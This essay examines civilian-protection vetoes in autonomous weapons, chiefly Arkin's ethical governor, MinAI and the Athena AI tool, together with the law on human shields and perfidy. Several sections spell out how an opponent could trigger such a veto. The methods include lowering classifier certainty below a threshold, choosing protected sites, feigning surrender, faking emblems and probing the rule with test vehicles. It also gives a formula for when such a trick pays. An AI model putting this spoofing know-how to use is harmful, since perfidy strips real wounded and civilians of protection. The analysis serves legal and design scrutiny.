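# Human shields, perfidy and sensor spoofing against weapons that hold fire to protect civilians

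## Weapons that hold fire: the law they apply and how the veto works

A civilian-protection veto is a rule inside a weapon or targeting system that stops an attack when it detects protected people, objects or signals. Researchers in the United States and Australia have published designs for such vetoes since the late 2000s. The most ambitious design checks each proposed attack against a coded version of the laws of war. A more modest one aborts a strike only when a sensor finds something on a short list, such as a red cross on a roof. Either design could save lives if it worked, but it would also give opponents a reason to study the rule, because anyone who can make the weapon detect a protected person can make it hold fire.

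Samuel White, Jonathan Kwik and Dora Velenczei imagine such a veto in the Lieber Institute's *AI-on-AI Perfidy and the Law of Armed Conflict* (2026). A surveillance platform spots a convoy on a contested highway at dusk. The vehicles broadcast recognised humanitarian transponder codes, move like an evacuation, and have digital signatures that match entries in a registry of protected vehicles. The classifier labels the convoy as medical and recommends against engagement. A second system, which controls the weapons, accepts the label and withholds authority to strike. The systems hold fire because signals match stored data, without anyone reading a flag or an armband. The convoy then turns out to carry loitering munitions, drones that circle before they strike. Up to that point, the veto has worked as its designers intended, and it would have spared the people inside if the vehicles had been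 ambulances.

### The law behind the veto

A veto encodes rules from international humanitarian law, the treaties and customs that govern conduct in war. Many of these rules appear in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 supplement to the Geneva Conventions. The United States and Israel have not joined the Protocol, but its basic rules on attacks still bind them as customary law.

Distinction is the duty to direct attacks only at fighters and military objectives. In *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts*, a paper for the Australian Army Research Centre, Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues (2026) stress the often overlooked point that this rule begins as a permission. Soldiers may deliberately kill enemy combatants, and the counterpart is a ban on deliberately attacking anyone else.

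Protected status belongs to people and objects that an attacker may not legally target. Civilians and medical units have it, as do fighters who are *hors de combat*, or out of the fight, because they are wounded or captured or have surrendered. Geneva Call's *The Use of Unmanned Systems in Armed Conflicts* (2025), a booklet from a humanitarian organisation that works with armed groups, lists attacks on all of these, and on humanitarian missions and cultural property, among the typical violations by users of unmanned systems. It also says that a person surrendering must clearly express the intention to surrender and must abstain from hostile acts, a condition that matters for any machine. *Attacks on the medical mission* (2026), a blog post from the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), treats the special protection of hospitals as obvious and identifies enforcement as the problem.

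Status is harder to code than this list suggests because it can change within minutes. The ICRC (2026) warns that autonomous weapons have particular trouble with attacks on people, whose protection may change just before a strike, and a similar difficulty with objects that become military objectives because of how they are used. A house becomes a military objective when a mortar team moves in, but recognizing the change depends on context that a general target profile captures badly.

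Proportionality bans attacks whose expected civilian harm is excessive compared with the expected military advantage, so an attacker may go ahead knowing that civilians will probably die, provided the harm is not excessive. A veto that blocks fire whenever it detects a civilian is therefore stricter than the law. A veto that follows the law more closely has to estimate both the harm and the value of the target, and the designs below differ on whether a machine should attempt those estimates.

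Article 57 of Additional Protocol I also requires a party to take all feasible precautions in attack, including checking that the target is what the planners think it is. Völkerrechtsblog's *Lessons Learned from the Minab School Strike* discusses a 2026 case in which this check failed and a missile hit a girls' school in Minab, Iran, killing at least 165 schoolgirls. Internal American investigations reported by the New York Times suggest that outdated data had led the targeting process to identify the school as a military base. A veto in the weapon could in principle add a precaution after planning, but it would have to use new observations of the scene, because a veto that relied on the same outdated database would not have stopped the strike.

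### The ethical governor, step by step

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, and his colleagues published their design for an "ethical governor" in 2009, with funding from the US Army Research Office. They named it after the governor on James Watt's steam engine, which kept the machine within safe limits. Arkin's version sits between the software that proposes actions and the hardware that carries them out, and it checks every proposed lethal action. If the action belongs to the set of unethical lethal responses, the governor replaces it with the null response, and the weapon does not fire.

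The sensors and their software first assign each relevant thing in view a pair (p, λ), where p is a class such as "combatant" or "noncombatant" and λ is a measure of certainty. Doubt about whether someone is a combatant counts against firing, because people set a threshold τ for each class before the mission begins. Suppose τ for "combatant" is 0.95. A figure classed as a combatant with λ = 0.90 is not an eligible target, and the system may manoeuvre for a better view. At λ = 0.97 the figure passes, and the next check begins.

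An evidence generator then combines the perceptual data with maps, mission information and the proposed action, and turns them into logical assertions, such as that the target is inside the kill zone or close to a medical facility. It posts these to a shared store, the "blackboard", and recomputes them each time a new proposed action arrives. The prototype's rules use propositional logic, in which a statement is either true or false, so any degrees of certainty the sensors reported have been lost by this point.

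The rules themselves are small data records. The prohibition on attacks near cultural landmarks looks like this, with its longer legal description left out:

| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Type | Prohibition |
| Origin | Laws of war |
| Brief description | Cultural proximity prohibition |
| Activity | Active |
| Logical form | TargetDiscriminated AND TargetWithinProxOfCulturalLandmark |

In the last line, the prohibition applies when the system has identified a target and that target is near a landmark. The coded rule is broader than the law behind it, which protects the landmark, because the rule also protects any enemy soldiers beside it.

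A component called the constraint interpreter compares the assertions with the active rules in a fixed order. It checks the prohibitions first, and if any of them is true, the weapon holds fire. If none is true, it checks the obligations, which are mission rules of the form "enemy convoys must be engaged". At least one obligation must be true, or the weapon holds fire even though no law forbids the shot. In *Responsibility and Lethality for Unmanned Systems*, Arkin, Wagner and Duncan defend this second requirement on grounds of accountability, arguing that a lethal act should rest on an explicit instruction that one person has written and another has accepted, so that investigators can later trace the act back to them.

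When either test fails, the interpreter sends a suppression message to the "lethality permitter", the gateway between the controlling software and the aircraft's or vehicle's actuators. The permitter converts the outgoing command into a nonlethal one. In the prototype, this means the drone resumes its mission. The planning software also receives the list of rules that blocked the shot, so that it or a human commander can look for another course of action. A separate branch of the algorithm handles surrender and injury by changing the target's status to noncombatant and notifying friendly forces to take a prisoner.

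An attack that passes both tests must then pass the collateral damage estimator. It starts with the weapon most effective against the target and considers every release position from which that weapon would neutralise the target. It rejects positions that would break a prohibition, such as those where the blast would reach a hospital. For each remaining position it estimates "carnage", a measure that covers structural damage and casualties among civilians, enemy fighters and friendly troops, and it keeps the position with the lowest figure. If that figure is too high for the importance of the target, or if no position is lawful, it repeats the search with a less effective weapon. When no weapons remain, it returns a failure and the drone does not fire. As written, the search stops at the first weapon with an acceptable position, so it may miss a less harmful option using another weapon on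 board.

The limit on collateral damage depends on a grid that the designers filled with hypothetical values. They graded military necessity from 1 to 5. A target at level 1 justifies no collateral damage, level 2 allows low damage, levels 3 and 4 allow medium, and level 5 allows high. The prohibitions apply at every level, so the governor rejects a release position that would damage a hospital, however valuable the target.

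Arkin's group tested the design in two simulated drone missions. In one, enemy fighters gather for a funeral in a cemetery inside the kill zone. The default command is to attack, but the governor suppresses the strike because the cemetery counts as a cultural landmark. The group took the case from a September 2006 Associated Press report about Taliban fighters whom the American military declined to bomb.

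In the other, less clear-cut mission, a small enemy convoy at necessity level 2 stands between a hospital, a crowded apartment building and a stationary taxi. The drone carries missiles and 500-pound bombs, whose performance figures are invented. The bomb has a 90% chance of neutralising such a convoy and endangers civilians within 2,000 feet, while the missile has a 20% chance and endangers them within 20 feet. The governor finds a release point for the bomb that leaves both buildings undamaged, and permits the attack even though the people in the taxi may die. It would reject a release point that damaged the hospital, but it counts the taxi's occupants only as expected casualties.

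### Who can change the rules

The prohibitions that encode the laws of war are stored in the governor's long-term memory, and changing them requires "two-key" permission. Rules of engagement, the orders that tell a force when and where it may use its weapons, are stored in short-term memory and change from one operation to the next. The thresholds τ are also specific to each mission. This gives commanders some influence over the veto, because a lower threshold for "combatant" makes more targets eligible without changing any legal rule.

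Arkin and his co-authors added a "responsibility advisor" to make people answerable for these settings. Before a mission, the operator enters their name, military ID number and the date of their last training, then picks a mission that a superior has already approved. The screen shows each obligation in plain text, one at a time, and the operator must accept every one. It then shows any prohibitions that have changed since the training date, along with relevant cases from the news. Finally, the operator types their name to take responsibility for the deployment.

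The same component handles overrides during the mission. The governor sets a variable, permission-to-fire, to true or false, and an override flips it:

final permission = governor's setting XOR operator's override

XOR, or "exclusive or", is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true. An override therefore lets the weapon fire when the governor has forbidden it, and stops the weapon when the governor has allowed it. The formula treats both directions alike, but the procedure makes it harder to fire than to stop. One person can stop an attack with immediate effect, like an emergency stop. Firing against the governor takes coded authorisation from two people, ideally the operator and his or her immediate superior. The operator must read an explanation of each rule the shot would break and tick it off. The system then logs the override and notifies legal counsel, both in the US military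 and at international authorities.

Arkin and colleagues justify the override by drawing on the philosopher Michael Walzer, who thought that a leader might override the laws of war only in the face of an "imminent catastrophe" and would carry the guilt for doing so. They still generally advise against using it and suggest that it may be wise to leave it out, since the system could then err only by failing to fire. An override lets two officers acting together get round the law, but without it nobody can correct a veto that rests on a mistake or a trick.

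### What the prototype took for granted

All of this ran in MissionLab, a program for specifying and simulating robot missions. In a feasibility test of the responsibility advisor, an experimenter played a naive user and confirmed that the screens showed the right obligations and prohibitions. These exercises show that the logic is consistent, but they provide very little evidence of how the governor would perform with real sensors, because the designers assumed that machines could achieve accurate target discrimination, with a usable measure of uncertainty, in the confusion of a battlefield. The designers called this a major assumption.

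In *Lethal Autonomous Systems and the Plight of the Non-combatant*, Arkin calls his work "baby-steps" and does not claim to have a solution ready for the field. He lists target discrimination on the spot and recognizing people who are *hors de combat* among the profound technical problems still to solve. He sees no fundamental scientific barrier, though, and expects that robots could eventually comply with the law better than soldiers do, partly because they would not need to protect themselves and so could wait when identification was uncertain.

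More recent assessments give little reason to drop the caveat. GIGA (2026), a policy paper from the German Institute for Global and Area Studies, states that the autonomous weapons in use in Ukraine, Gaza and Sudan cannot reliably tell civilians from combatants in complex urban settings. This claim covers many different systems and does not settle what a purpose-built detector could do. But if it is even roughly right, the governor would be applying its careful rules to unreliable information about who is a civilian.

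### MinAI: a shorter list and no weighing

In *Artificial Intelligence in Weapons*, the Australian researchers Galliott and Scholz (2018) regard Arkin's governor as the most advanced attempt at a "maximally-just" system, one that reasons about everything the law permits and requires. They think such reasoning is error-prone, especially where interests conflict, and that it moves moral decisions further from humans. They propose instead "minimally-just" AI, or MinAI, in which an elementary suppressor can cancel a human-ordered strike under a narrow set of hard-coded conditions. These cover protected symbols such as the red cross, protected locations, signs of surrender (including electronic beacons) and fighters who are *hors de combat*. *AI in Weapons*, an earlier conference version by Scholz and Galliott, included fighters *hors de combat* only "potentially".

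MinAI leaves proportionality to people, who choose the target, weigh the expected harm and supply the target data outside the weapon, through the ordinary military process. The weapon then compares what its sensors detect in the target area with its list. If it detects something protected that nobody expected, it abandons the order and follows a failsafe instruction instead. An ambulance that drives into view a few seconds before impact is supposed to stop the strike, but a hospital that the planners took into account is not. Galliott and Scholz also rely on this feature in their reply to critics who say that opponents will fake protected symbols.

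A veto limited to symbols, sites and surrender leaves out most ordinary civilians, who wear no sign of their status. One of the disasters with which Galliott and Scholz motivate their proposal is a guided bomb that hits a railway bridge as a passenger train crosses it. Their list as stated would not protect the train, which bears no protective emblem and is not surrendering. Adding ordinary civilians to the list brings back the recognition problem that Arkin assumed away. Galliott and Scholz offered a conceptual model rather than a working weapon, and argued that states should test it, with open sharing of code and data. They noted that adding MinAI to an existing weapon would trigger a fresh legal review under Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, which obliges states to check whether new weapons are lawful.

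### What armed forces use now

Recent public accounts describe planning checks and operator alerts, but none clearly describes a fielded weapon that aborts on its own when it recognises a protected emblem or a surrender. Some critics argue that armed forces have neglected the idea. Just Security's *A Feasible Precaution Ignored* argues that AI targeting algorithms fail to recognise protected emblems, and it mentions Israel's April 2024 strike on a visibly marked World Central Kitchen aid convoy. The strike does not prove that an algorithm was at fault, but it shows that a marking achieves little when nothing in the chain of attack acts on it.

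The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, reissued in January 2023, requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise appropriate human judgement over the use of force, according to The Cove, the Australian Army's professional-development site. The closest American equivalent to a veto is used during planning. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?* describes the Collateral Concern Check Framework, made by the software company Palantir. It searches a circle around a proposed target for schools, hospitals, housing and similar sites, but a human officer makes the decision. The search always includes the No Strike List, a worldwide register of certain civilian facilities. The user decides how wide the circle is, which other data to include and how many checks to run. Because the list can be out of date, Palantir wants to add fresher sources such as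 phone locations and recent video.

David Deptula, a retired Air Force general, told the magazine that he welcomes such tools for campaigns like the one in Afghanistan. He does not expect them to be used in a war with China, where he foresees thousands or even tens of thousands of targets a day.

The system that descends most clearly from MinAI is an Australian targeting tool. *A Method for Ethical AI in Defence* (Roberson, Bornstein and colleagues, 2022) describes how the company Athena AI built it on MinAI's ethical foundations from 2018 onwards. The co-authors are describing their own project, as they include Stephen Bornstein, who co-founded the company, and Jason Scholz, who devised MinAI with Galliott. The tool's classifier looks for signs of surrender, non-combatants, protected symbols and signs of injury, which is close to MinAI's list with civilians added. Lawyers, ethicists and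 engineers wrote a 70-page legal and ethical framework for the tool, and the team reviews the framework every six months.

When the tool finds a protected person or object, it alerts an operator that this is not a lawful target and displays its confidence level. Unlike its model, it does not cancel the attack. The human operator remains responsible for the decision and can disregard the warning.

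The American company SightLine Applications later bought Athena AI. In *Eyes at the Edge*, an Inside Unmanned Systems interview about the purchase, Bornstein says the technology enables a "wave-off", for example if a civilian enters the strike radius. That sounds nearer to a true veto, but he does not explain whether the software or a person calls off the attack, and he adds that humans must authorise the use of force. He also says that in a test by Australia's Defence Science and Technology Group, military controllers who direct air strikes decided faster and more lawfully with Athena's help, in a scenario where civilians and protected persons kept changing roles. The magazine calls the product "battle-tested", but its only evidence is the seller's account of this exercise.

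An alert protects civilians only if the person who receives it changes what they do. Boshuijzen-van Burken and her colleagues tested this in 2024 with trainee officers at the Australian Defence Force Academy. The trainees watched filmed encounters and decided whether to shoot. In one series, a stranger emerged from a cabin in civilian or military clothes, holding a rifle or a camera. Some clips carried labels that imitated the output of a tool like Athena AI, and some of those labels were wrong. The labels made no significant difference to the trainees' choices, at least in simple situations where people trusted their own eyes. An operator who sees a target poorly, or only through a sensor feed, has much less to check the label against.

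## Why a predictable refusal to fire can be triggered on purpose

A detector that mistakes a bread van for an ambulance has made an ordinary error that the driver did nothing to cause. Engineers can estimate how often this will happen by testing the detector on a few thousand vehicles, but the estimate is no longer reliable when an opponent chooses what the detector sees. Suppose the detector reports a medical mark on 2% of unmarked trucks in trials. An enemy commander could expect about that share of his unmarked trucks to be spared by chance, but the figure no longer applies once he paints red crosses on them.

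Someone can exploit the software even when it is working perfectly. If an ammunition truck displays a red cross, a detector that reports a red cross is correct. Better cameras would reduce ordinary errors, but they would also detect misused emblems more reliably.

When an opponent uses real civilians as shields, holding fire may still be the right decision. Lin, Bekey and Abney (2009), in *Robots in War*, describe a robot that is ordered to attack a house known to harbour insurgents, detects many children inside and refuses. They ask whether the officer should defer to a machine that may have a better view of the situation. If the insurgents brought the children in because they knew the robot would refuse, the refusal still saves the children and there is no error for an engineer to fix, but the insurgents have learned that keeping children in the house protects it from attack.

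### Four entry points in the ethical governor

Arkin's governor is a good design to examine for weaknesses because his group published its steps. *Criticizing Ethics According to Artificial Intelligence* (2024) observes that the system has to classify a situation before it can apply the coded rules. An opponent who controls what the sensors detect can therefore get the result he wants from rules that work exactly as written, without breaking into the software.

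A fighter in civilian clothes can keep the system from firing without passing for a civilian, because he only has to bring its certainty that he is a combatant below the threshold τ. If τ is 0.95, a coat over his rifle that lowers the certainty from 0.97 to 0.94 is enough. He has to keep up the disguise, since the system may manoeuvre for a better view. Lin and colleagues report that some experts think it too difficult to build a machine that can tell combatants from non-combatants, particularly when insurgents pose as civilians.

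An emblem or a protected site can trigger one of the governor's prohibitions, and one is enough to stop the attack. But the prototype protected fighters more at some sites than at others. The landmark rule protected every fighter in the simulated cemetery, whereas the convoy near the hospital was safe only from a bomb that would damage the building. The governor could aim to one side because, in the prototype's invented performance figures, the bomb hits fighters within 1,000 feet but damages buildings only within 500. An opponent who had read the paper would therefore choose the cemetery over the street outside the hospital. Near the hospital, he would need other protected buildings around him to leave the governor nowhere to drop the bomb. Even then the governor would try the missile, which is much less reliable, so the convoy would be much safer but not immune.

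Human shields are people whose presence an opponent uses to protect a target from attack. They raise the expected civilian harm, but the governor tolerates more harm as the target's value rises, and the people in the taxi were not enough to protect even a minor convoy. Shields therefore offer the least protection to the most valuable targets, which commanders most want to protect. The prohibition on striking a shrine applies whatever the target's value, so an opponent with a valuable target to hide has a reason to prefer a shrine to a crowd. Any veto that protects sites absolutely but weighs harm to people against the value of the target would create the same preference.

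Feigned surrender changes the target's status, and the published algorithm does not test whether the surrender is genuine. Of these inputs, it is the most dangerous to troops on the weapon's own side, because the governor responds by calling soldiers to capture a person who may be pretending to surrender.

Civilian dress and human shields are less likely to stop Galliott and Scholz's MinAI from firing, because ordinary civilians are not on the list of what it must not attack and it does not estimate harm. False emblems and false surrender can still stop it. In one respect this is worse, because an emblem is much easier to fake than a crowd.

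Arkin would also have limited the problem by restricting where the machines were sent. In an essay in The World (2013), though written before his 2009 book appeared, he intends them for total war and not for places with high concentrations of civilians. Disguises and shields would be less useful where there are few civilians to imitate or hide behind. But an opponent could still paint on a false emblem, and one under fire in open country would have good reason to move into a town. Arkin acknowledged that the restriction ran contrary to many of America's military involvements at the time.

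### Escaping an attack and preparing one

An opponent can trigger a veto to gain immunity from attack, or to get close and then strike. The convoy that White, Kwik and Velenczei imagine for the Lieber Institute does both, since its false signals get it past the weapons and its loitering munitions can then attack.

The same false mark can serve either purpose, but the consequences differ for the side that holds fire. If an ammunition truck escapes under a red cross, that side loses a chance to destroy it but may find it again tomorrow. If the truck drives up to a checkpoint and explodes, soldiers die. A veto that is tolerable on a high-altitude drone might therefore be unacceptable on a gun that guards a gate.

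Human soldiers usually have some protection against enemies who exploit their restraint to attack them, because their rules let them defend themselves. *Afghan Rules of Engagement* (2009), an opinion piece in New Politics, quotes an Associated Press report that the American commander in Afghanistan would soon order troops to break away from fights with militants hiding among villagers. It adds that the order still allowed massive force near civilians when the troops were in "imminent danger". A fighter could use a village to end a firefight under such an order, but he would lose much of the village's protection if he used it to ambush the troops.

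Arkin argues for robots that need not protect themselves, which means deliberately giving up some of their defence. Lin and colleagues accept that a readiness to hold fire would be a major safeguard against killing non-combatants, but they doubt that it is practical to leave a robot costing between $100,000 and several million dollars unable to defend itself. An enemy might trap a hesitant robot, recover it intact, and then study or reprogram it, whereas tanks and aircraft usually suffer heavy damage before capture. They suggest that designers may have to compromise between a more ethical robot and one that is harder to capture. They see a similar problem with a "kill switch" for shutting down an out-of-control robot, since an enemy who found out how to trigger it could use it too.

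### When triggering the veto pays

A commander who thinks about faking protection has to compare what he would gain with what the trick would cost. Let V be the value of what he would lose in a strike, s the chance that the weapon would destroy it if he did nothing, and q the chance that the weapon detects his false signal and holds fire. If c is the cost of the signal, including any legal or political risk, the trick pays when

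q × s × V > c

In a hypothetical case, a truck carries cargo worth $200,000 and has a 20% chance of being destroyed on its journey, and a false emblem would protect it 95% of the time. The emblem is then worth $38,000 to the commander (20% × 95% × $200,000), and the paint costs him a few dollars. This calculation leaves out his scruples, which might decide whether he uses the emblem.

He can count on a high q only if he knows the rule or can discover it. Much of the rule is public because a veto encodes published treaties, and Galliott and Scholz want states to share the code and data as well. Settings such as τ would presumably be secret, but he could test their effects by sending cheap vehicles down the road and seeing which survive. A machine's consistency makes these tests more reliable. If a weapon normally destroys half of the trucks that pass, five marked trucks in a row would get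 through by luck only about 3% of the time, so five safe journeys are good evidence that the mark works.

Soldiers are harder to test in this way because they interpret their orders differently. The Harvard Law School International Human Rights Clinic's *Tackling Tough Choices* (2016) lists "excessive subjectivity" among the shortcomings of the American rule on hostile intent, which lets soldiers fire at people who appear to be about to attack. According to a post on the international politics blog Duck of Minerva, the clinic warned that flawed rules and poor application in the field produced "erroneous determinations of hostile intent", in which soldiers killed or injured civilians, even though deaths caused by pro-government forces fell from 828 in 2008 to 341 in 2013. Inconsistent judgement makes a deception less reliable, but it also endangers real civilians, who cannot rely on their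 status to protect them.

The trigger must also be practical to use, without too much expense or risk. Paint and civilian clothes are cheap, but a commander who uses real shields may lose the support of the people he puts at risk, and a man who pretends to surrender has to stand in the open. Finding a trigger that works can also be expensive, but the attacker can reuse it. If a thousand weapons run the same software, an attacker who learns how to stop one can stop all of them until somebody notices and issues an update. A trick that fools one human patrol may fail against the next, especially if the first has passed on a warning.

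Fast decisions also make deception easier, because a false signal has to last only until the system decides. A person who watches an ambulance for an hour may see men unload mortar rounds from it. Automated systems do not have to decide quickly, but armed forces want them partly for their speed, and a commander who uses them for that reason leaves less time for a disguise to fail.

Finally, the refusal must be worth more to the opponent than what it takes to trigger it. A force that rarely hits anything gives its opponents little reason to fake protected status, because s is low. As its weapons become more accurate, each refusal becomes more valuable to the other side, whether a soldier or a program decides to hold fire.

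### The fighters in the cemetery

Arkin's group modelled its cemetery mission on an event in which soldiers applied rules of engagement. In July 2006 a surveillance camera photographed a large group of Taliban fighters standing in rows in an open field in southern Afghanistan. According to CBS News' *U.S. To Probe Leaked Photo Of Taliban*, the military put their number at more than 100, while NBC News, whose correspondent published the photograph, put it at 190. American forces considered attacking but did not. They said in a statement that they had watched for "a significant period of time" and determined that the group was in a cemetery, probably at a funeral for insurgents who had died in a coalition operation earlier that day.

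The military did not directly say why it had held back. An unnamed Army officer told NBC that his colleagues had been excited to find the group in a drone's sights, then frustrated that their rules of engagement did not let them bomb the funeral. If he was right, the fighters' location saved them. The law may have required less restraint. Geiß and Siegrist, in *Has the armed conflict in Afghanistan affected the rules*, find that rules of engagement in that war became in some respects more restrictive than the law, for policy and operational reasons. An opponent can exploit such a restriction just as well as a legal one.

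The Taliban had dead to bury, which is enough to explain why they were at the cemetery, and nothing in these accounts shows that they went there for protection. The case is evidence that a site can stop a very valuable strike without requiring anything extra of the people there, but it is only weak evidence that anyone planned it.

The decision could still have taught others what to do, because anyone could now read that a cemetery had apparently protected more than a hundred fighters from an armed drone. The military acknowledged the decision on 13 September, after defence officials had first tried to block further publication of the photograph, according to the security news site OODA Loop (2006). But the military left room for a different decision next time. It said it had not struck "at that specific location and time", and CBS News reports that defence officials had repeatedly refused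 to promise always to avoid such sites, because militants often sought cover there.

Arkin's group removed this ambiguity when it turned the case into code. The coded rule applies no matter how many fighters are present or how often they return. An enemy commander could therefore plan on the governor holding fire, whereas a Taliban commander in 2006 could only hope that the Americans would hold back again.

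He could not have relied on human shields with the same confidence. *Taliban Tactics May Have Led to Civilian Deaths* (Gilmore, 2006) reports that in October 2006 NATO's supreme commander in Europe blamed civilian deaths in Kandahar province on the Taliban's habit of using human shields. The attacking side made this claim while NATO and the Afghan government were still investigating. If the claim was correct, the presence of civilians did not prevent the attack.

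### How abuse uses up the signal: an invented example

In an example with invented numbers, a road carries 100 ambulances and 900 military vehicles. A weapon's sensor detects a medical mark on 95% of the ambulances and wrongly detects one on 2% of unmarked military vehicles. The mark is the only evidence available to the weapon.

If no military vehicles carry false marks, the sensor detects marks on 95 ambulances and 18 military vehicles, so a vehicle that appears marked has an 84% chance (95 ÷ 113) of being an ambulance. Suppose instead that 30% of the military vehicles, or 270, carry false marks, which the sensor detects as reliably as real ones. It detects the marks on about 256 of them and wrongly detects marks on another 13 military vehicles that have none. The chance that a vehicle that appears marked is an ambulance falls to 26% (95 ÷ 364), although the sensor is as accurate as before.

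| Military vehicles with false marks | Ambulances seen as marked | Military vehicles seen as marked | Chance that a vehicle seen as marked is an ambulance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95 | 18 | 84% |
| 83 (about 9%) | 95 | 95 | just under 50% |
| 270 (30%) | 95 | 269 | 26% |
| 900 (all) | 95 | 855 | 10% |

Consider a weapon that holds fire only when a vehicle is at least 50% likely to be an ambulance. With 82 false marks on the road, it still holds fire on vehicles that appear marked. The 83rd lowers the probability below 50%, and every real ambulance on the road loses its protection, even though more than nine-tenths of the military vehicles carry no false mark.

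False marks can destroy the signal even if no commander wants that. A false mark raises the chance that the weapon will spare a commander's truck from 2% to 95%. If he is the first to cheat, the probability that a marked vehicle is an ambulance drops by less than one percentage point, and everyone who uses the mark shares that loss. The second commander faces nearly the same choice, and so does the eightieth. A commander who expects the others to cheat cannot save the signal by being honest, and if he expects them to be honest, his one false mark will probably not destroy it. He therefore does better by cheating either way, unless his truck happens to be the one that decides whether the signal survives.

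The collapse at 50% also assumes that someone is tracking the true figure. A classifier's certainty score depends largely on its training data, so it could stay at 84% while the true figure fell to 26%. The weapon would then keep sparing the cheats until people discovered the problem and changed the setting. Soldiers would probably lose trust more unevenly, since a patrol that had been fooled would grow suspicious while its neighbours still waved ambulances through. A single update to a fleet of identical weapons could withdraw protection everywhere on the same day.

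A stricter threshold changes who suffers. If the weapon may fire only when it is 95% certain that a vehicle is military, it will never fire at one that appears marked, because even if all 900 military vehicles carry false marks, a vehicle that appears marked is only 90% likely to be military. On this road, the strict threshold therefore works like a veto on firing at any vehicle on which the sensor sees a mark. At 30% abuse, the weapon spares the same 95 ambulances as before, but it also lets 269 military vehicles through instead of 18. The other five ambulances, whose marks the sensor missed, remain at risk.

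Under such a veto, real ambulances stay protected for as long as the attacker is willing to leave it switched on. Abuse harms the attacker under the veto, whereas under the 50% threshold it harms the wounded. The compliance paradox concerns the veto, and is the claim that the more faithfully a system respects protected status, the more an opponent gains from faking it.

Whether anyone stops the cheating depends partly on whose wounded lose protection. A force that moves its own casualties along the road has a reason to punish officers who misuse the mark, since its own ambulances will be among those at risk. If the ambulances belong to an aid organisation or to the other side, the force that cheats loses very little when the mark stops protecting them.

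## Human shields: using real civilians to stop an attack

Human shields are real civilians, so a closer look will not expose them as it might expose a false red cross. Schmitt, in *Human Shields in International Humanitarian Law*, describes three ways in which shields can deter an attack. The attacker may be unwilling to kill people who were forced into danger, or may fear news pictures of the dead. With enough civilians present, the attack also becomes disproportionate and therefore illegal. Schmitt thinks that shield users usually want the publicity. If he is right, they can gain even when the attack goes ahead, because the deaths weaken support for the attacker's war. A weapon's veto, if it worked, would prevent those deaths, but shield users could then rely on it to stop the attack.

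### What the law forbids

Article 51(7) of Additional Protocol I bans parties from using the presence or movement of civilians to make places immune from military operations, and from directing civilians' movements to shield military targets or operations. Fighters who slip into a column of refugees to escape an air strike break the first rule, even if the refugees never notice them. Fighters who order villagers into a barracks yard break the second. *Human Shields*, an entry in an online guide to humanitarian law, calls moving civilians to a target "active" shielding and moving a target to civilians "passive" shielding, both of which are illegal.

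Intent separates shielding from the ordinary mixing of soldiers and civilians in war. An army that retreats along a road full of fleeing families does nothing illegal by being there, but it breaks the law if it mingles with them to avoid attack. Schmitt admits that intent can be hard to prove, but he thinks it was obvious during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, when Iraqi fighters on the roads regularly veered towards civilian vehicles when American attack helicopters appeared.

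Article 58 adds a duty that does not depend on intent. As far as feasible, a party must move civilians under its control away from military objectives and avoid placing military objectives in or near densely populated areas. An army that sets up its headquarters in a crowded district for its good telephone lines may break Article 58 without using anyone as a shield.

Shielding is a war crime, unlike a breach of Article 58. The Rome Statute, the treaty that governs the International Criminal Court, lists shielding as a crime in wars between states, and prosecutors must show that the accused intended to shield a target or to help or hinder military operations. Additional Protocol II, which covers civil wars, does not mention human shields, but *Rule 97. Human Shields*, from the Red Cross's study of customary law, finds that the protocol's general protection of civilians prohibits using them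 as shields.

Using a person as a shield can be unlawful even if attacking the target would still be legal. Schmitt argues that the Fourth Geneva Convention's ban on using people to make a place "immune" covers using them to divert enemy fire, whether or not the attack would be lawful. On this reading, forcing one prisoner to sit on a tank is shielding, although a single expected death would rarely make an attack on a tank disproportionate.

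Buildings can lose their legal protection once soldiers use them. A veto that still protects such a building gives the soldiers more cover than the law does, though any residents who remain still count as civilians. During the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq placed aircraft next to the ancient temple at Ur, where the landmark rule in Arkin's governor would have protected them.

### Forced shields, volunteers and bystanders

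A forced shield is someone whom a party uses without their consent and perhaps without their knowledge. A volunteer chooses to be near a target to hinder an attack. Many other civilians live or work near targets without anyone using them as shields.

Civilians who stay near a military target are voluntary shields only if they stay because they want to complicate the enemy's operations. Schmitt points out that villagers may instead remain beside a military base because they are too old to leave, afraid of the journey or unwilling to abandon their property.

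Whether a human shield is a volunteer matters because civilians lose their protection from attack for as long as they take a "direct part in hostilities". A civilian who fires a rifle at soldiers plainly does, but lawyers disagree about one who only stands in front of a target. Schmitt thinks voluntary shields take a direct part, since they deliberately protect something that contributes to the enemy's military action. They may even protect it better than armed guards, because an attacker can choose to face gunfire but cannot lawfully go ahead once the expected civilian deaths are excessive.

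The ICRC counts voluntary human shields as direct participants in hostilities only if they create a physical obstacle to the attack. Adil Haque, a law professor, takes a narrower view in Just Security's *Human Shields in the (Updated) Dept of Defense’s Law of War Manual*. He would require the obstacle to be an integral part of a military operation that is likely to directly cause serious harm.

If fighters store rockets in a room below a family's home because the family's presence would deter an attack, the family are forced shields, even if they don't know the rockets are there. If the fighters chose the room for convenience, the family are bystanders, although the fighters may have broken Article 58. A camera outside would record the same house in both cases. Human Rights Watch made this distinction in an August 2006 report on the war in Lebanon, which Schmitt quotes. It found that Hezbollah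 had occasionally stored weapons in or near homes, which it called a serious violation, but found no case of deliberate shielding.

A crowd on a bridge is harder to classify, partly because some of the people may only be crossing it. During NATO's 1999 air campaign, civilians gathered on bridges in Belgrade and other Serbian cities, and Schmitt cites them as volunteers who may have acted without their government's encouragement. In his view, people who stand on a bridge to save it from bombing take a direct part in hostilities, so their deaths do not count in the proportionality calculation. Under the ICRC's test they would remain protected, because a crowd does not physically stop a bomb. But if the same crowd blocked enemy infantry from crossing, its members would be a physical obstacle and could lose their protection.

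A volunteer who blocks a doorway to keep soldiers from reaching a gunman meets the ICRC's test more easily. According to a reply on Just Security, the ICRC's guidance treats civilians who voluntarily and deliberately block an attack as direct participants, and therefore as lawful targets. Haque would also ask what the gunman was doing. If he was firing on the soldiers, the volunteer might be part of an operation likely to cause serious harm, but a woman who ran to the door to save her brother from arrest probably would not be. A volunteer in the doorway would not block a drone attack, so she would stay protected under either test. Even Schmitt, who accepts that voluntary shields are lawful targets, sees little practical purpose in aiming at them.

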